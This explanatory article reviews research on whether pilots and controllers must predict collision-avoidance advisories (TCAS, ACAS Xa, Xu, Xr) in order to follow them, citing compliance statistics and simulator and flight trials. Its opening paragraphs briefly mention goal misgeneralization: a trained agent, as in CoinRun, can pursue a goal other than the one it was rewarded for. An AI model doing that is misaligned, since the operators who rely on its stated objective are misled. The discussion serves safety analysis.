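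Telling operators the objective doesn't help them anticipate goal misgeneralization, and may make their predictions worse. The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted, and an operator who knew it would have been more confident, wrongly, that the agent would go for the coin. The planner in the 2020 study calculated its plans from its stated objectives, so it was unlikely to pursue anything else, but a trained network can learn to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

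It is also hard to tell how well people understand an objective. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviewed earlier user studies and found no comprehensive way to measure this. A pilot might be able to recite the terms of a reward but not predict what the controller will do in a storm.

Engineers could also tell operators what training left undecided. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes something similar for robots that learn a reward from demonstrations. The robot names, in terms people understand, the features that the demonstrations left ambiguous, and asks for new demonstrations that cover them. For the controller trained over flat country, engineers could warn pilots that its training never distinguished height above sea level from height above the ground. Better still, the engineers could fly it over a simulated plateau before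 it enters service and tell pilots what it did.

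## Must pilots and air traffic controllers predict an advisory to accept it?

A pilot with a mistaken mental model of a collision-avoidance system can still follow its advisories. If the system announces "climb" and the pilot climbs at once, the aircraft is just as safe whether or not the pilot expected the advisory. On this view, airlines need only train pilots to follow advisories and back the training with rules. The opposing view is that pilots check an advisory against their own judgment, and hesitate or do something else when the two disagree.

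International procedures rely on training and authority to get pilots to follow advisories. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft (Stroeve, 2023, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*). The rule matters because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their advisories. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while their TCAS advised a climb. They collided with an aircraft whose crew was following its own advisory to descend.

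Predicting an advisory is different from agreeing with it. Pilots can predict many TCAS alerts and still think them unnecessary. A "descend" advisory may also startle them, yet make sense as soon as they glance at the traffic display. Evidence that pilots reject advisories they disagree with therefore does not by itself show that they must predict an advisory to accept it.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

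Pilots do not always follow TCAS advisories, despite the system's authority. Stroeve cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters near 20 large US airports between 2008 and 2016 in which the first advisory was "climb" or "descend". Excluding parallel approaches, pilots responded 62% of the time. In a European analysis of 1,176 advisories, eight seconds after the first advisory appeared, pilots had ignored it or moved the opposite way in 10% of cases. For "climb" and "descend" alone, the figure was 27%. These advisories require more of a pilot than "level off" does, which may be why pilots follow them less often.

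In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, the most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of answers, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In another 15%, the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11%, the ground was too close. Pilots who cited the other aircraft or the ground had information that they thought outweighed the advisory, and they might have acted the same way even if they had predicted it perfectly. But surveys may miss the effect of surprise, since a pilot who froze for several seconds may not remember freezing or want to report it.

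### Showing pilots the rule behind an alert

In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) tested whether people agree with alerts more readily when the display shows the rule that triggers them. They simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where two aircraft descend side by side and one may stray toward the other. In their earlier experiments on this task, pilots did not conform to a modified version of TCAS in 40% of approaches, and the aircraft lost safe separation more often in those cases.

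Twelve people took part in the new experiment: three flight instructors, six others with some flight experience, and three students with none. Each flew 36 approaches and indicated when the aircraft alongside was blundering toward them. They were free to disagree with the alerts.

The researchers compared two alerting rules. One used a fixed zone, between the approach paths, that the other aircraft should not enter. People in the earlier experiments had judged the danger in much the same way. The other rule, a prototype from MIT, performed better but was harder to picture because its boundary changed shape with each new piece of information about the other aircraft. The display showed one of these rules or neither, and the alerts followed one of them or were switched off. Combining the three displays and three alerting conditions with four traffic scenarios gave 36 runs.

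Without alerts, displaying either rule significantly shifted people's reactions toward the moment when that rule would have triggered. When the alerts followed the fixed-zone rule, showing the zone brought people's reactions significantly closer to the alerts, but so did showing the MIT boundary, which contradicted those alerts. When the alerts followed the MIT rule, people reacted soonest after the alert if the display showed the same rule, but their reactions varied too much for the trend to be significant.

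Pritchett and Hansman conclude that agreement improves when the display matches the alerting logic. Their results only partly support this, since a mismatched display also helped with one kind of alert. The experiment also can't separate understanding from prediction, because someone who watches an aircraft drift toward a displayed boundary knows both why the alert will sound and roughly when. The researchers measured when people reacted, but not whether airline crews would carry out an avoidance maneuver.

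Pilots may resist a command because they feel a need to confirm it first. The system might fail, it might lack information they have, or they might trust their own reasoning more. Because alerts are rare, pilots have few chances to see the system work, and false alarms give them reason to doubt it. A pilot who checks a command and then follows it counts as compliant, so compliance rates understate how often pilots check.

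Checking takes time that pilots may not have. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet per second. If a pilot told to climb at that rate spends an extra five seconds checking the advisory, the aircraft will be 125 feet lower than it would have been. That is more than the 100-foot vertical limit for a near-collision, so the delay alone could cause one.

A display that makes the reason for an alert obvious should let pilots check the alert faster. But Pritchett and Hansman warn that this works only if pilots can grasp the logic quickly, and that some systems may be too complex. ACAS X is probably one of them, since engineers could display the predicted paths of both aircraft but could hardly display the costs in a table with millions of entries.

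### Remote pilots and a target that kept moving

NASA has tested two other variants of ACAS X with pilots. One, ACAS Xu, is meant for large uncrewed aircraft that a pilot flies from a ground station. It can advise the pilot to turn to a target heading, to climb or descend, or to do both at once. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a human-in-the-loop simulation in which 16 active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft each flew four 45-minute trials, with six planned encounters per trial.

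In preliminary tests, pilots took more than seven seconds on average to respond to a first advisory to turn, exceeding the five-second limit. For the main trial, the ground station therefore filled in the new heading or vertical speed, so the pilot only had to click "Send".

| Pilots' response to ACAS Xu | First advisory | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 2.89 seconds | 2.68 seconds |
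| Time allowed | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Responses within the time allowed | 97% | 70% |
| Compliance with advisories to turn | 88–98% | 51% |

Pilots also complied with 64 of 68 vertical advisories (94%). *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020), the published paper on the trial, likewise reports that compliance dropped substantially when the target heading changed.

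The 51% may partly reflect how often the target heading changed. In early testing, it could change as often as once a second. The researchers thought pilots would find this unacceptable, so they limited the display to one new heading every five seconds. Pilots still saw an average of four or five headings for each advisory to turn. When a new heading appeared, they were usually still turning in the right direction, and some saw no need to do anything more.

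Suppose ACAS Xu advises a 60-degree right turn, and the aircraft turns at three degrees per second, as it did in the trial. Five seconds later, the target changes to 75 degrees. The aircraft has turned 15 degrees at most, so for now it should keep turning as it is. But unless the pilot sends the new heading, the aircraft will stop 15 degrees short of the new target. The pilot may also expect another heading in five seconds and decide to wait for it. In that case, the pilot ignores the change partly because they have predicted the system's behavior well.

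*UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pilots' answers to questionnaires after the trial. The pilots rated the alerts and guidance as effective (4.5 out of 5) but were largely undecided about whether resolution advisories were stable (3.8). Most opposed letting the aircraft carry out advisories by itself, because they wanted to be able to prevent an undesirable maneuver.

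The developers then changed the logic to reduce the number of updates. In a small check with a researcher at the controls, the first update came about 11 seconds after the advisory instead of about five, but later updates still followed every four or five seconds. Monk and colleagues suggest starting with a larger turn, which would need fewer corrections.

The trial is good evidence that pilots can comply with a first advisory without much prediction. They responded in under three seconds on average, which left little time to work out why the system advised a turn, and the researchers had arranged about 61% of the encounters with advisories to produce an advisory without an earlier alert to maneuver. But the pilots only had to click "Send", which is much easier than steering an aircraft off its path by hand. They also had no cockpit window view that might have contradicted the advice, and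 nobody asked them what they expected next.

### Helicopter pilots who could see the ground

Pilots on board do have that view. *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters and for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Twelve helicopter pilots each flew 30 encounters. When they flew the advisories by hand, they began to maneuver after about two seconds on average.

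The pilots deliberately contradicted 20 advisories, or 7.6% by the paper's count. In ten cases, they followed an advisory to descend until they thought the ground was too close, then leveled off or climbed. That version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data, so the pilots had important information that the system lacked. In three other cases, they climbed or descended instead of turning, sometimes because the advised turn would have taken them in the same direction as the other aircraft.

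Advisories to turn initially called for a heading change of about 64 degrees on average, but the final target was about 111 degrees. Only four of the 211 advisories kept their first target throughout, so the first target was a poor guide to the whole maneuver. Nine of the 12 pilots complained that such advisories lasted too long, changed too often or demanded larger turns than necessary.

In a third of the encounters, the aircraft carried out the advisory automatically unless the pilot intervened. Pilots contradicted nine advisories in these encounters and eight when flying by hand, so the effort of maneuvering was probably not the reason. Seven of the 12 pilots preferred the automatic version.

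NASA then tested six helicopter pilots in a simulator that moves like a real aircraft and shows terrain and traffic through the windows (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*). Each pilot flew 60 encounters, split between cruise, hover and approach. Half used a configuration similar to TCAS. The other half used one that gives earlier guidance about which directions to avoid, so a pilot can often maneuver before a resolution advisory becomes necessary. The researchers had trained the pilots to follow the system unless they thought doing so was unsafe.

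| Share of resolution advisories not fully followed | Configuration similar to TCAS | Configuration with earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 18% | 11% |
| Hover | 13% | 46% |
| Approach | No resolution advisories | 18% |

Every refusal behind the 46%, which the paper's abstract gives as 0.4, came from a pilot who leveled off or climbed because of the terrain while an advisory to descend was still active. In the configuration similar to TCAS, ACAS Xr stops advising descents below 750 feet above the ground. The other configuration treats the ground as if it were another aircraft and can advise a descent much closer to it. The pilots could have learned to foresee these advisories after a few encounters, but the terrain would still have been a reason to refuse them.

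Pilots also disliked "level off". On approach, 82% of refusals came from pilots who chose to climb or descend instead. The researchers found that leveling off often failed to put enough height between the aircraft, so the pilots had some reason to refuse. There were two near-collisions on approach in each configuration, and none in cruise or hover. Rorie and colleagues recommend removing "level off" from approaches and adjusting the ground feature to what pilots find comfortable. In both cases, pilots' refusals exposed behavior that engineers wanted to change, and a training program that taught pilots never to refuse would have hidden it.

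The pilots' comments match their actions fairly well. In *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr* (Smith and Rorie, 2024), four of the six pilots admitted to disregarding some advisories they considered inappropriate, for example because the advisories led too close to terrain or left too little separation. They said seeing another aircraft through the window influenced their responses, and they sometimes maneuvered by what they saw instead of the advisory.

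The pilots' ratings alone would have overstated how readily they followed the advisories. They gave the configuration with earlier guidance an average of 4 out of 5 for how comfortable they felt following its advisories at low altitude, but in the hover they followed nearly half of them only partly or not at all.

### Advisories that pilots disliked but followed

The flight test of ACAS Xr produced the opposite pattern. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, by Rorie and Smith, describes encounters between two real helicopters over Long Island Sound in October 2023. Two NASA test pilots took turns in the helicopter that carried ACAS Xr. The helicopter flew some of the advisories automatically, and the pilots overrode none of these.

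The pilots still objected to advisories in three encounters that count as full compliance. In one, the system turned the helicopter through 122 degrees, in the same direction as the other aircraft. In the other two, the advisory went from "climb" to "level off" and back to "climb" within seconds. The pilots thought the aircraft were not yet far enough apart to level off, and said the switching made the system seem unreliable.

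Rorie and Smith suggest several reasons why the pilots let the system continue. None of the flights was below 1,500 feet, so the ground was never a concern. The questionable advisories may not have become dangerous enough to justify stepping in. The pilots could also see the other aircraft, and the planned paths kept the two apart even if neither maneuvered. An airline pilot who met an unexpected aircraft in cloud would have none of this reassurance.

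The test was also small, with about 22 resolution advisories. If pilots refused 10% of advisories at random, the chance of seeing no refusals in 22 would be 0.9²², or about 10%. The result is therefore compatible with the lower refusal rates from the simulator.

These two pilots complied without agreeing, which supports the view that training and authority can secure compliance. But their remarks suggest that such compliance may not last. A pilot who follows several advisories that seem wrong may trust the next one less. Neither the simulations nor the flight test lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

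### What a missing response costs

In Stroeve's computer simulations of TCAS II and a development version of ACAS Xa, neither system made up for pilots' refusals. Older validation studies mostly used a simulated pilot who always responds in the standard way or never responds. Stroeve instead ran each encounter many times, varying the sensor errors and the pilot's response. Pilot performance contributed most to the remaining risk of a near-collision, followed by the type of encounter and then by sensor errors. Whether pilots responded affected the risk much more than which of the two systems they used.

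The traditional calculation, which Stroeve also describes, makes it easy to see why. If R is the probability that a pilot responds, the probability of a near-collision is

P = R · P(response) + (1 − R) · P(no response)

P(response) is the probability when the pilots of both aircraft follow their advisories, and P(no response) is the probability when the pilots of one aircraft don't. Suppose these are 2% and 12% for an older system, which are invented figures. Suppose also that a newer system reduces them by 20% and 47%, in line with EUROCONTROL's comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS.

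| Probability that the pilot responds | Near-collisions, older system | Near-collisions, newer system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 62% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

If every pilot responds, the risk is only 0.4 percentage points lower with the newer system than with the older one. If only 62% respond, the risk rises by 3.8 points with the older system and 1.8 with the newer one. An airline with the older system would reduce its risk more by raising the response rate from 62% to 90% than by installing the newer system and leaving the rate at 62%.

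The formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds, and it treats every response as standard. Stroeve found that conventional estimates of near-collisions were often too low compared with his own, and consistently more so for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, possibly because ACAS Xa tends to alert later, which would leave less time for a slow response.

Ignoring an advisory may also be less dangerous in real flights than in simulations. A simulated pilot who doesn't respond continues on the same path, while many real pilots who ignore an advisory have seen the other aircraft and are steering around it. This reduces the danger, provided they are looking at the right aircraft and its crew doesn't maneuver toward them.

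The optimization that produces ACAS X already includes a model of how pilots respond, so engineers can allow for pilots who don't follow advisories. If engineers assumed that more pilots would refuse, the resulting policy might issue earlier or stronger advisories. But pilots who already consider many alerts unnecessary would then receive more alerts that they might ignore.

### Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

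Air traffic controllers don't take part in choosing a resolution advisory, and usually learn of it when the pilot reports a maneuver. In the ACAS Xu trial, two people who acted as air traffic controllers said informally that they found the operations acceptable. Both knew this kind of research well, so their view is weak evidence about air traffic controllers in general. Other tools advise air traffic controllers on how to separate two aircraft well before a collision-avoidance system would react, and they can accept or reject that advice.

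Hilburn, Westin and Borst studied whether air traffic controllers accept automated advice more readily when it matches how they work. They recorded how participants solved simulated conflicts between aircraft. When they later showed participants their own solutions as if they had come from automation, some participants rejected them.

If people accepted advice whenever it agreed with their judgment, nobody would have rejected their own solution. Those who did may have distrusted it because they thought a machine had produced it, or they may have changed their minds. If an air traffic controller would choose the same solution to the same conflict only 80% of the time, one replayed solution in five would differ from their choice on the day, and they might reject it without any prejudice against machines. Researchers could separate the two explanations by presenting the same solutions as a colleague's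 work. If participants still rejected them as often, distrust of automation could not be the reason.

Either explanation is a problem for developers who hope to win acceptance by training a tool to imitate each air traffic controller. The tool could copy a controller's habits perfectly and still have some of its advice rejected. It would also be less familiar to the colleague who takes over at the end of the shift.

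### ACAS Xa enters service

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gained European approval in March 2025 and is also approved in the United States. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published figures on how often airline pilots follow its advisories in service.

NASA's trials can't fill this gap, because the variants they tested differ from ACAS Xa, which advises only on vertical speed. Its pilots won't have to follow a moving target heading. The "level off" advisory is a more relevant concern, because the tuning of ACAS X replaced many climbs and descents with it, and helicopter pilots often refused it when another aircraft was close. Airline pilots may well accept it more readily, since it often tells them to do what they had already planned.

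Ground stations already receive advisories by radio from many airliners, and analysts have used this data to measure how pilots responded to TCAS. Once enough aircraft carry ACAS Xa, analysts could compare responses to ACAS Xa and TCAS in similar encounters. This would show whether pilots comply, but only a prediction task in a simulator could show whether they predicted the advisory.
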